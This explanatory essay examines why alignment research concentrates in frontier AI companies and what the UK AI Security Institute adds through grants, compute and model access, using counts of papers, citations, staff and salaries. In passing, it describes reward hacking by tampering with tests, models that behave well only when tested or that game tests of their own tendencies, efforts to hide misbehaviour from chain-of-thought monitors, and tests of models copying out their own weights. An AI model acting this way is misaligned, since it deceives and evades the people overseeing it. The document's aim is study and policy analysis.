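# Why most alignment research is done inside AI companies, and what public institutes can add through compute and model access

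## What alignment research is and who does it

Alignment research is work on getting artificial intelligence (AI) systems to do what their developers and users intend, and on checking whether they do. Much of it happens inside the companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These frontier developers own the models that researchers most want to study, control the computing power needed to study them, and employ many of the people who know how to do the research. Since 2023, several governments have set up research institutes. One of them, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), has given outside researchers grants and computing time and has tested companies' models before release.

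Nobody yet knows how to align AI systems reliably. In November 2026, AISI wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

### Alignment, safety and usefulness

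Developers train a model by rewarding outputs that score well on some measure, and the measure rarely matches exactly what they want. A coding model rewarded when its programs pass tests, for example, may learn to tamper with the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking. Geoffrey Irving, who led alignment teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming AISI's chief scientist, told the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that companies have tried very hard to get rid of it and that their released models still do it.

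Other alignment research is about future models whose work people can no longer check. One proposal is debate, in which two models argue opposite sides of a question and a person who could not have answered it alone decides who won. Beth Barnes tested the idea at OpenAI by having people, in place of models, debate physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. When a debater found a way to win dishonestly, Barnes changed the rules to prevent it. But she could not stop dishonest debaters from making an argument so long and tangled that the honest debater suspected a mistake somewhere and could not find it. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* still lists these "obfuscated arguments" as a problem to solve.

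AISI's programme illustrates the range of safety research, the wider field that includes alignment. Some of its teams study risks, such as whether AI can help with cyberattacks, dangerous science or crime, how it influences people, and whether it could escape human control. Others study remedies through safeguards, control and alignment research. Safeguards researchers try to stop people from misusing a model, for instance with filters that block certain requests. Control researchers assume that a model may have harmful aims and look for monitoring and restrictions that would contain it anyway. Alignment research, in the narrow sense, is the study of how to make a model that does not attempt harm.

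Capability testing measures what a model can do. It is part of safety research when the skill is dangerous, but it does not show what the model tends to do with that skill. AISI's researchers call this tendency the model's propensity, and alignment research studies it. Product work aims to make a model more useful to customers, whether or not anyone learns how reliably it follows their intentions.

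These are differences of purpose, and the techniques overlap. Any count of alignment papers or researchers therefore depends on what the person counting decides to include.

Training a model to follow instructions is an example of alignment research. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from the model and mark the better one. A second model learns from those marks to score answers by how likely people are to prefer them, and the developer then adjusts the original model to produce high-scoring answers. The AI Security Institute classes RLHF as an alignment technique, and companies have also used it to turn programs that only continued a text into assistants that people pay for.

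Irving's account of Sparrow, a DeepMind model from about 2022, shows how hard it is to separate alignment research from product development. His team had trained Sparrow to answer factual questions and avoid racist remarks, then trained it to write poetry as well. It still avoided racist remarks when answering factual questions, but it readily wrote racist poems. The same project therefore involved both product work, in teaching a chatbot to write poetry, and an alignment result, in finding that its good behaviour did not carry over to poems. Counting all instruction training as alignment research would include much of companies' ordinary product development, while excluding all of it would omit one of the field's main techniques. It seems more defensible to include studies of whether and how such training fails, and to exclude its routine use.

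Tests of cyber skills distort the count in another way, because they make up a large share of public institutes' work. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models that anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tests as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This comparison helps governments judge how soon attackers may have certain tools, but it did not test whether either model does what its users intend, so it is safety research rather than alignment research.

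Yet AISI's agenda also includes tests of whether a model could break into its developer's systems and copy out its own parameters. The hacking tasks may look much like those in other cyber tests, but these tests address the risk that a model acts against the people in charge of it, so the results matter to researchers working on control or alignment. Counting every cyber test as alignment research overstates the role of public institutes and also adds the tests that companies run on their own models.

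*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares five companies with six American universities. It draws on 9,439 papers about generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, of which 1,178, or about one in eight, fall under "safety and reliability". That category includes alignment, testing and subjects such as model bias. The companies' research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing while their attention to bias declined, so even within this dataset, their share of safety papers can differ a good deal from their share of alignment papers. The comparison does not include nonprofits or public institutes.

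### Models, post-training and compute

A large language model is a network of billions of numbers, called weights, that turn an input text into an output text. Developers set these weights in two stages. In the first and longest training run, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. The second stage, post-training, shapes how the model behaves. Developers show it examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly rated attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one form of this. Many alignment techniques are changes to post-training, so researchers who cannot run post-training on a strong model cannot test the changes they propose.

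Compute is the processor time this research takes. The processors are usually GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many simple calculations at once, and compute is usually measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour, so a thousand GPUs running for a day use 24,000 GPU-hours. A single GPU would need nearly three years to do the same work. The unit is rough because a new chip does more in an hour than an old one.

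Most frontier developers keep the weights of their best models on their own servers, and outsiders can usually only send in text and read the output, although there are several levels of access between that and full inspection. Anyone can download, inspect and retrain the weights of an open-weight model. AISI treats this as a safety problem, because users can train away a model's refusals. The same freedom lets alignment researchers outside AI companies run many experiments they otherwise couldn't, though usually on models somewhat behind the best.

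### The organisations

Four kinds of organisation do alignment research. Frontier developers study the models they are building. Irving describes their plans as some mixture of close monitoring, training in which models help to supervise themselves, and character training, which tries to give a model good general dispositions. By his account, Anthropic relies more on virtues and explanation, with a handful of hard rules, while OpenAI relies more on rules and has many more of them.

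University researchers rely mostly on grants, publish openly, and bring expertise from disciplines that companies have less reason to hire from. The Alignment Project, a grant fund that AISI launched in July 2025, supports work in subjects including complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

Nonprofits get most of their money from donations and can commit to an approach that isn't meant to lead to a product. Irving's new organisation, Resolution, plans to combine mathematical theory with small experiments meant to reproduce problems that he expects in far more capable systems.

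Public institutes are government-funded bodies that study or test advanced AI. They can draw on the state's security expertise and its standing with companies.

These categories overlap, and some testing firms fit none of them. Irving has worked in three, and OpenAI and Anthropic help fund the Alignment Project.

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a temporary government team. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute on 26 October 2023 (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*), and it opened on 2 November, during the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It took over the taskforce's safety research and evaluations, while its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, kept the job of finding uses for AI in public services (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*). It was called the AI Safety Institute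 until 14 February 2025, according to a note at the head of Irving's *Why I joined AISI*.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives three reasons for creating the institute. Developers' own safety research followed no common standard of quality. Most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the leading companies, where no outsider, including governments, could verify the results. Some tests also needed secret knowledge that only governments have. The institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its functions were to evaluate advanced systems, drive basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. Its research would focus on work that others could not or did not take up. The institute is not a regulator, does not declare any system safe,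 and takes no responsibility for decisions to release one.

The AI Security Institute describes its job much as it did originally. It aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it also works with companies to make their systems safer. Alignment is one of many research areas there, so not all of its 100 or more technical staff are alignment researchers.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count bodies like AISI in ten other countries, including France and Japan, in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). The names can be confusing. Canada's AI Safety Institute is also abbreviated CAISI, and WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) calls the American body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

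### The argument in five premises

The case for supporting alignment research outside companies with public computing and public access to models depends on five premises, any of which could be false.

1. Most alignment research takes place in companies. Papers, full-time researchers and money are all possible measures, and they may disagree. The premise fails if companies account for less than half on most of them once routine product work and general capability testing are out of the count. The British government's remark about evaluations in 2023 does not settle this, since it concerned testing and came without figures.

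2. The work gathers there because companies hold the scarce inputs, namely frontier models, compute and experienced staff. OpenAI makes the same claim about models and compute, and says that independent researchers often find work that depends on them difficult. If that is right, research that needs neither should be less concentrated in companies. Irving's observation that the companies have not built large theory teams fits the prediction, although he puts it down to culture and history. If theorists who need only a whiteboard turned out to cluster in companies as well, salaries or prestige would be a better explanation, and handing out compute would do little to move the work.

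3. Research done in companies lacks forms of independence that matter. There are two separate complaints here. The UK government objected that outsiders could not check companies' results. Irving, in *Reflections on AISI*, is more concerned with the choice of what to study: he thinks that the companies' particular strengths, their cultural preferences and some groupthink keep their safety work within a fairly narrow set of strategies. Evidence against the premise would be company researchers who regularly publish findings that embarrass their employer, outside checks that regularly bear them out, and a range of company projects as wide as the range outside.

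4. Public bodies can supply those inputs to people outside. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* offers grant-holders cloud computing for experiments beyond the usual reach of academics, and AISI's own staff get to test models before release. A test by AISI staff is not the same as access for a university laboratory, however, and the premise needs both to count for something. It fails if the compute is too little for the experiments that matter, or if access is too shallow or too easy to withdraw. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share models, and that in 2026 its access lapsed for 17 days after a request from the White House.

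5. Doing so yields findings that the companies would not have produced. When Irving left DeepMind he assumed that most of the safety research he cared about fitted better inside a company, and he now calls that "a bad take". He wrote this as he was leaving to start a nonprofit, so he has an interest in the answer. OpenAI concedes that in many kinds of useful inquiry the companies have no comparative advantage, which perhaps carries more weight coming from a company, even in the announcement of its own gift to the Alignment Project. Neither statement is a finding. The premise would look weak if publicly supported projects mostly repeated what companies had already done or were about to do. Nobody can observe what the companies would have done otherwise, so the best evidence in its favour would be results that contradict a company's claims, or progress on a line of work that the companies had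 left alone.

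## How large the companies' share is, by papers, people and money

The companies' share of alignment research ranges from about a tenth to nearly all of it, depending on whether it is measured by papers, citations, researchers, money, or influence on the models people use. The available counts cover safety research in general, so any figure for alignment alone is an inference.

### Papers

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Ilan Strauss and three colleagues, is the most detailed comparison of companies with universities. Of the 1,178 safety and reliability papers it covers, 383 came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and 795 from six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington), so the companies' share is 33%. Many papers have authors in several places, so the team also divided each paper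 among its authors' employers. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper. On this basis the companies have 255 papers and the universities 438, which raises the companies' share to 37%.

Strauss and colleagues searched OpenAlex, a public database of research, for papers with terms such as "language model" or "GPT" in their titles or abstracts. OpenAlex has no papers from Anthropic, so they added work from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They kept papers that mentioned at least one of 23 terms, including "alignment", "privacy" and "testing", which roughly halved the set. They then used an OpenAI model to check the titles and abstracts, which removed about two-thirds of the remaining papers. The model also sorted the rest into eight categories.

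Two of those categories are too broad for this question. The alignment category includes work on making systems "functional, helpful, and harmless", and the testing category includes performance benchmarking. The count therefore includes some product work and general capability testing, both of which premise 1 excludes. The companies' papers are concentrated in these two categories, so a stricter count might well lower their share.

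Strauss's eleven institutions are also a small part of the field. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counts safety articles across all of AI. ETO's *AI safety* counts 11,829 articles from American organisations between 2019 and 2024, about 21% of the world total, which implies some 56,000 articles worldwide. Strauss's sample is deliberately narrower, but it omits every university outside the United States and nearly all of those inside it.

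*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, is a wider and more recent count. It covers every paper accepted since 2019 by the three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), except for NeurIPS 2026, which is still to come. A language model classified all 55,794 papers by title and abstract and put 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, under AI safety. This definition is narrower than Strauss's because fairness and truthfulness were separate classes. A little over a quarter of the safety papers (621) are about alignment training or supervising models whose work is hard to check.

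Google DeepMind staff appear on 107 of these papers, OpenAI staff on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51. Together that is at most 232 papers, about a tenth of the roughly 2,300 whose full text was available. Google DeepMind led the work on 42 papers, fewer than MATS, a training fellowship for safety researchers, which led 48, or Mila, an academic institute in Montreal, which led 46.

The true share is probably somewhat higher. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* estimates that its search missed about 10% of affiliations, and the figures above leave out Microsoft and Meta. Conference papers are also a poor record of what companies publish, because much of the research on their blogs never goes to a conference. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* gathered the research output of three developers up to 2025: 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from DeepMind.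 Only nine of the 2,328 conference papers are about control, which suggests that much of the newer safety work appears elsewhere.

### Citations

Counting papers gives a forgotten paper the same weight as one that changed the field. The usual correction is to count citations, the references from later papers, and this gives the companies a larger share.

*Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) found that in AI research as a whole, universities produced the vast majority of publications over about a decade before the current generation of chatbots, but papers with a company author drew significantly more citations. This citation advantage may be fairly new, because an earlier study reviewed in the paper, of five AI conferences from 2004 to 2016, did not find it.

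Strauss and colleagues found the same pattern in generative AI. The table gives their figures for all generative AI papers in their dataset, by employer, as before. Safety papers make up 12% of the universities' total and 16% of the companies'.

| | Five companies | Six universities | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,527 | 3,578 | 30% |
| Citations | 119,845 | 78,858 | 60% |
| Citations per paper | 78 | 22 | |

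The companies account for well under half of the papers but well over half of the citations, so a reader could quote this table accurately either for or against premise 1.

The companies' majority of citations depends heavily on which institutions are in the table. Google DeepMind, which here includes the rest of Google, has 69,453 of the companies' citations. Without it, the other four companies would have 39% of the remaining total. The six universities average about 13,100 citations each, so adding four similar universities would put the universities ahead, although adding companies such as Amazon or Nvidia would raise the companies' share. That share also depends on individual papers. The dataset lacks the roughly 13,000 citations of OpenAI's main paper on training language models to follow instructions, as many as the University of Washington has for all its 433 papers. Including them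 would raise the companies' share to 63%.

For safety papers alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations than any of the six universities. Strauss and colleagues estimate that, even after allowing for differences in topic, a company paper has up to about a 9% chance of being among the most-cited 1%, compared with 2% or less for a university paper.

The companies' lead is less clear across the wider field. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* ranked Google first for highly cited safety articles, ahead of Stanford and MIT. ETO's update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, ranked Carnegie Mellon first, and Oxford and the Chinese Academy of Sciences entered the top ten. These rankings compare single organisations and do not add up the companies' articles, but they give little sign that companies dominate.

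Citations measure attention as well as merit. Färber and Tampakis found that papers with company authors got considerably more attention online, and a paper about a model that millions of people use will attract citations for that reason alone. Strauss and colleagues add that citation totals don't measure originality, and that in many areas universities establish the ideas that companies later refine.

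### People

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the most useful public headcount. It lists 70 organisations that do technical safety research, with the equivalent of 645 full-time staff, or 620 excluding those that have closed. McAleese's estimate for 2022 was about 300. He used an AI search tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many people worked at each. The results are rough, and one nonprofit, Apart Research, appears twice.

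Anthropic has 40 people on the list, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. Together they have 90, or about 14% of everyone listed. University groups that are still active have about 130 people, and public bodies have about 50, nearly all at AISI. The remaining 350 or so work at nonprofits, fellowship programmes and smaller firms. AISI's 50 is the largest single entry, and it may be too low, given the size of the institute's technical staff.

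Another estimate makes the company figures look much too low. Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, gave a "rough estimate" of the number of safety staff at the leading companies. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of the workforce. About 200 of the safety staff were at OpenAI and two or three were at xAI.

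McAleese counts 15 people at OpenAI, while Olson counts about 200. Six months of hiring cannot plausibly explain the gap, so they must be counting different jobs. Mentat complains that the column does not define safety work. Olson's figure may well include people who handle misuse, filters and other protections for released products, while McAleese's seems closer to a count of people on research teams.

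McAleese's list has about 530 active people outside the frontier developers. If the companies have 373 people, their share is 41%, still less than half. This is a rough upper estimate, because it combines a broad definition of safety work inside the companies with a narrow one outside.

Olson argued that safety staff are a tiny part of these companies. They could still be a large part of the safety field, because the field is small. Neither headcount separates alignment researchers from people who work on other kinds of safety.

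### Money and compute

There is much less evidence about money. Developers announce how much they have raised and what data centres they plan to build, but published figures do not show what they spend on alignment. This is one reason commentators use headcounts instead.

By McAleese's figures, there are about six safety researchers outside the frontier developers for every one inside, so the companies would account for most of the spending only if each of their researchers cost about six times as much as one outside. With Olson's figure for the companies, each would need to cost only 1.4 times as much. Company researchers usually earn more and use far more compute, so a ratio of 1.4 is easy to believe, and six is possible once compute is included. The companies probably account for most of the money, but this is a guess based on unpublished salaries and GPU costs.

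The best-known figure for compute is the 20% that OpenAI pledged in July 2023 to Superalignment, a new team that was to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The pledge was for 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by then, over four years. Because this amount was fixed, it would have been a shrinking share of OpenAI's total as the company bought more chips.

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". People familiar with the team then told Fortune that it had never come close to receiving the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs. A published budget would therefore be useful only if it showed what researchers had actually used.

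### What the counts miss

Unpublished work is the main gap in the count of company research. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that the institutions in their dataset published less in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind, and they cite reporting that the company may be holding papers back for competitive reasons. To match the six universities on safety papers, the five companies would need unpublished research equal to another 183 papers, or about seven for every ten they published. That is a lot, but it isn't impossible, because some company research goes straight into training and never becomes a paper.

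Papers with both company and outside authors can be counted on either side. Google DeepMind's total at the three conferences is 107 if a paper needs only one author from the company, and 42 if the company's staff must have led the work. Färber and Tampakis use a rule like the first, which makes companies look larger. Strauss and colleagues split the credit for each paper among its authors, but this gives the person who had the idea no more credit than the tenth author.

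People with two jobs are similarly hard to count. Strauss and colleagues assign each author to a single employer, so a professor who also works at Google counts entirely toward either the university or Google. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* credits the work of MATS fellows to MATS unless someone else led it, even when their mentor works at a company. The field is small enough that counting a few dozen such people differently would change the companies' estimated share.

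Academic work that isn't labelled as safety may be a larger gap. In a comment on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a university researcher in technical safety objected that McAleese had counted only people at safety organisations. The commenter said that many academics do similar work without calling it safety, and that the list also missed Chinese research institutes. McAleese agreed with the main point. A language-model researcher who spends half the week on ordinary benchmarks and half on new alignment methods would not appear in his figures at all.

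The conference papers support this objection. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* searched for links to a list of known safety organisations and funders and found them in only about 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Most of the recent growth has come from researchers outside the organisations that McAleese counted.

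Some people argue that academia contributes at least as much to alignment as the specialists do. Universities employ so many AI researchers that even if only a small part of their work is relevant, the total could be large. For example, a robustness researcher who studies why a medical image classifier fails on scans from a new hospital may have no interest in alignment, but why a model's good behaviour breaks down in unfamiliar situations matters to alignment too.

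How much this adds depends on how much of the work applies to alignment. Sceptics argue that research done for another purpose tends to miss the hardest problems, such as a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Even an excellent robustness paper may not help with that at all. Nobody has a good way to measure how much of this work should count, and people who disagree about how advanced AI will work will give very different estimates.

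For premise 1, though, the discount matters less than it seems. Even if the roughly 1,700 conference papers with no link to a known safety organisation or funder were worth nothing, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would appear on at most 232 of the other 600, or 39%. Giving the 1,700 papers any weight lowers that share.

### Influence on deployed models

The companies' share is highest when measured by influence on the models people use. A university team can invent a better way to train a model, but only the developer can apply it to a model whose weights it keeps private, and the developer doesn't have to tell anyone whether it has. Companies therefore have almost complete control over which alignment methods reach the users of closed models. This influence is a poor measure of who did the research, however, because companies may use ideas from outside, and Strauss and colleagues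 note that researchers constantly move between universities and companies.

Premise 1 holds only if companies account for at least half of the total on at least two of the three measures. They have less than half of the papers and, on the available headcounts, less than half of the researchers. They probably spend the most money, but the figures needed to check this are not public. The premise therefore fails as worded. It is still true that a few companies produce much of the most-cited research on aligning language models and control which methods go into the strongest ones. This narrower claim may be enough for the rest of the argument, because universities cannot test a training method on a model they cannot train, however many researchers they have.

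## Why the work gathers where the models and the computing are

Frontier developers have four things that attract alignment research: compute, unreleased models and the training runs that produce them, high pay and experienced colleagues, and the ability to apply findings quickly to models that people use. The right remedy depends on which of these matters most. A government can buy compute, but it needs the developer's agreement to get access to an unreleased model, and it would struggle to match the salaries.

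### What five kinds of study need

Some alignment research needs none of these things, and some is impossible without them.

| Study | What it needs | Can an outsider do it? |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematical proof | Expertise and time | Yes |
| Interpretability on an open-weight model | The weights, and enough GPUs to run the model | Yes, on models somewhat behind the best |
| Behavioural tests through a public interface | An account and money for queries | Yes, but only on the version the public gets |
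| Reinforcement learning at full scale | A frontier model's weights, its training tasks and a great deal of compute | Only in miniature, on open-weight models |
| Inspecting the internals of a frontier model | The weights, or a developer willing to run the analysis | Only with the developer's permission |

A proof about debate starts from assumptions about what the debaters and the judge can do, and anyone can check whether the conclusion follows. Interpretability is the study of what the numbers inside a model represent and how they produce its outputs, so it requires a model's weights, though not necessarily the best model's. A behavioural test requires even less access, since the researcher only sends prompts and reads the replies.

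Reinforcement learning is harder to study from outside AI companies. A university group can train a small model on coding tasks and watch it learn to cheat, but it cannot tell from that experiment whether a frontier model, trained for far longer on far more tasks, would cheat in the same way or whether the same fix would work.

Irving once thought that most of the safety research he cared about was easiest to do inside AI companies, because they had the scale and deeper access to frontier models. In *Reflections on AISI* he attributes that view to his "AI lab blinders". He still thinks this is true of some research, such as work that needs full-scale reinforcement learning or full white-box access to the most capable models (the ability to inspect or change their weights and internal activity). But he now thinks he was wrong to assume that this research was the important part of the field.

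His two examples match the bottom two rows of the table. He does not say how large the slice is. A researcher who thinks the worst failures will appear only in the strongest models could accept his account and still want to work at a developer.

### Compute

Companies had far more compute than universities before the current generation of models. In a *Science* paper, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that companies' models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones, and that 96% of the largest models in any given year came from industry (summarised in Eastwood, 2023, *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*). In 2021, American government agencies other than the Department of Defense gave $1.5 billion to academic AI research. Google spent the same amount on DeepMind alone in 2019.

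Thompson contrasted AI with drug research, where a university can identify a new drug target at reasonable cost and leave the expensive clinical trials to a company. He argued that AI research is harder to split this way because a new function has to be built on top of the whole existing model. Many alignment methods also have to be built on top of a whole model.

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) puts industry's share of notable AI models in 2024 at nearly 90%, and the research group Epoch AI identified none that came from academia. In a survey of academic AI researchers the same year, a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

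However, four GPUs are enough for a lot of research. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers about 6,500 conference papers from 2022 to 2024 on large general-purpose models. Of these, 4,851 had an academic as senior author and 1,425 had a company researcher. The median accepted paper used four GPUs. Only papers on pre-training, the long first training run, used significantly more than the rest. This is encouraging for alignment researchers, who often work on post-training instead.

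Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 first authors, whose projects lasted a median of 123 days. Four GPUs running continuously for that long provide about 11,800 GPU-hours. A company with a thousand GPUs could therefore do the computing for a typical academic project in about half a day, and for several variations within a week.

The median probably understates how much computing the work took. Only about one paper in six gave the number of GPUs, and when Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with their authors' own accounts, 65 authors had used more than the paper stated. The larger problem is that the figures cover only completed experiments, so they leave out a researcher who needed a thousand GPUs, had four, and gave up.

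Memory is a limit too. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 235 billion weights, which fill 470 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. Four A100s, the type of GPU that Hao and colleagues found most often, together hold at most 320 gigabytes. Researchers can compress the weights, but then they are studying a slightly different model.

Academics seem less worried about compute than one might expect. *Resource Democratization* (2024) reports a survey in which more than 500 AI researchers expressed more concern about talent and data than about compute, with few differences between academia and industry. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that most academics did not name compute as a major reason they might leave for a company, though heavy users of compute worried about it more.

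In an interview with AIhub, a website about AI research, one of the survey's authors suggested that academics without much compute have already settled into subfields and projects that do not need it. If so, this would explain both the survey answers and the four-GPU median, and neither would show what these researchers would study if they had more. In alignment, the result is probably plenty of work outside AI companies on small models and very little on whether the findings hold at full scale. A grant of computing time may also do little at first for a researcher who has spent ten years on projects that do not need it.

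### Unreleased models and training runs

Developers save copies of a frontier model, called checkpoints, during training. Researchers can compare these to find out when an unwanted behavior appeared and which stage of training produced it. An outsider who has only the released model cannot do this, even with more compute.

OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* describes work that depends on this access. The team studies whether people can rely on a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, to catch misbehaviour. Its systems monitor OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs. A university can build a similar monitor and try it on an open-weight model, but it cannot find out what misbehaviour the monitor would have caught in OpenAI's runs, or whether training has since taught the model to hide that misbehaviour.

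Developers can choose to share some of this. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* (2026), an advertisement for its Model Transparency team, offers pre-release access to several frontier models and mentions "unique access to reasoning traces from multiple labs", which implies that no other outside group has the same access.

### Pay and colleagues

AI researchers were moving to companies well before the salaries of the chatbot era. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago summarises a study that followed 42,000 AI researchers through American employment records. By 2019, 68% of them worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001. Over that time, the earnings of the top 1% in industry rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in 2015 dollars, while those of the top 1% in academia rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The earnings of people who left academia for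 good rose by 63% compared with those of similar people who changed jobs within it. Those who left also published 65% fewer papers a year, so paper counts will tend to miss some of the work they do after leaving.

*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) found a similar shift towards the top technology firms among 150,000 computer scientists between 2005 and 2020. Both studies cover AI or computer science generally, and their data end before ChatGPT's release.

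The pay gap has since grown. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives ballpark figures of $50,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher, $1 million for most researchers at frontier developers, and over $30 million for a few stars. *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites a reported offer from Meta to one researcher of $250 million over four years.

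Alignment jobs pay less than that but far more than university jobs. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) advertised $350,000 to $500,000 in San Francisco, and OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026) offered $295,000 to $445,000 plus equity.

Anthropic and the AI Security Institute (AISI) both recruit in London, so their pay can be compared more directly. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026) listed a salary of £250,000 to £270,000. AISI expected to fill its Model Transparency job at £85,000 to £95,000, and its highest pay band is £145,000. AISI also makes a pension contribution worth 29% of base salary, but base salary is only about half of the total, so the contribution is roughly £13,000. A researcher who qualified for both jobs could nearly triple their pay by moving from AISI to Anthropic.

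Pay is partly a consequence of the other causes. Epoch AI attributes the highest salaries to the size of the market and the shortage of compute. One researcher's improvement to a model can reach almost a billion ChatGPT users. Even the developers can run only a limited number of large experiments, so they will pay a great deal for someone who is slightly better at choosing which ones to run. A university that matched the salary still couldn't offer the researcher experiments of that size.

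Access to colleagues also matters. Epoch AI points out that top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors have not run. A new employee can ask a colleague whether an idea has already failed, which an outsider may need months to find out.

Many people turn down the higher pay at AI companies. The AI Security Institute's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, and Irving left DeepMind for a government salary.

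### From a finding to a deployed model

An outsider who finds a better way to train models can publish it, but before a developer uses it, the developer's staff have to notice the paper, rebuild the method, check that it works with everything else they do to the model, and decide that it is worth the trouble. When the idea comes from inside the company, the person who had it can do much of this work. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science*, another job advertisement, describes the team's work as both publishing results and "integrating promising techniques into the models OpenAI deploys".

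This strongly attracts people who want their work to be used. It also gives the company a commercial reason to pay for that work, because a model that understands what its users want is easier to sell as well as safer in one respect.

Some researchers see that as a reason to leave. When Irving explained in 2024 why he had joined AISI, he wrote that technical safety work at AI companies improves safety but also speeds up AI progress overall. He thought the benefits were often worth it, but the tradeoff made him uneasy, and he was relieved to be doing work he felt sure was good.

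Premise 2 therefore holds best for the bottom two rows of the table. Higher salaries would not enable a university to run reinforcement learning at full scale or look inside a frontier model, so access to computing and models determines where that work happens. For the other three rows, pay and the path to deployment better explain why someone would choose a company.

Theoretical research needs no GPUs, so it should help separate the effect of high pay from the effect of access to computing. Irving observes that the companies have not built large theory teams, which suggests that high pay alone doesn't draw every kind of research inside. But the companies decide whom to offer high pay to, and they may not have wanted many theorists, which weakens this evidence.

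### How far open-weight models close the gap

Outsiders may need little permission from developers if they can download a model nearly as good as the best. Epoch AI (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, measured this gap in capability with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. It found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier measured the lag at three months and 7 points.

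In April 2026, for example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored 159.4. Kimi scored slightly below Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released five months earlier. The scores are imprecise enough that the uncertainty ranges for Kimi and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap.

The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and AISI's cyber tests gave four to seven months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses a different composite score and finds that GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time scored 60. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, are more optimistic and argue that newer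 open-weight models can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

Four months is a short delay for many purposes. AISI's Model Transparency team has privileged access to closed models but still runs experiments on open-weight ones, which suggests that open-weight models are useful in their own right. The team has reproduced a finding that models which learn to cheat on their training tasks can go on to misbehave in other ways, and it has identified open-weight models that game tests of their own tendencies. A problem that appears in models from several developers is less likely to be an accident of one company's training.

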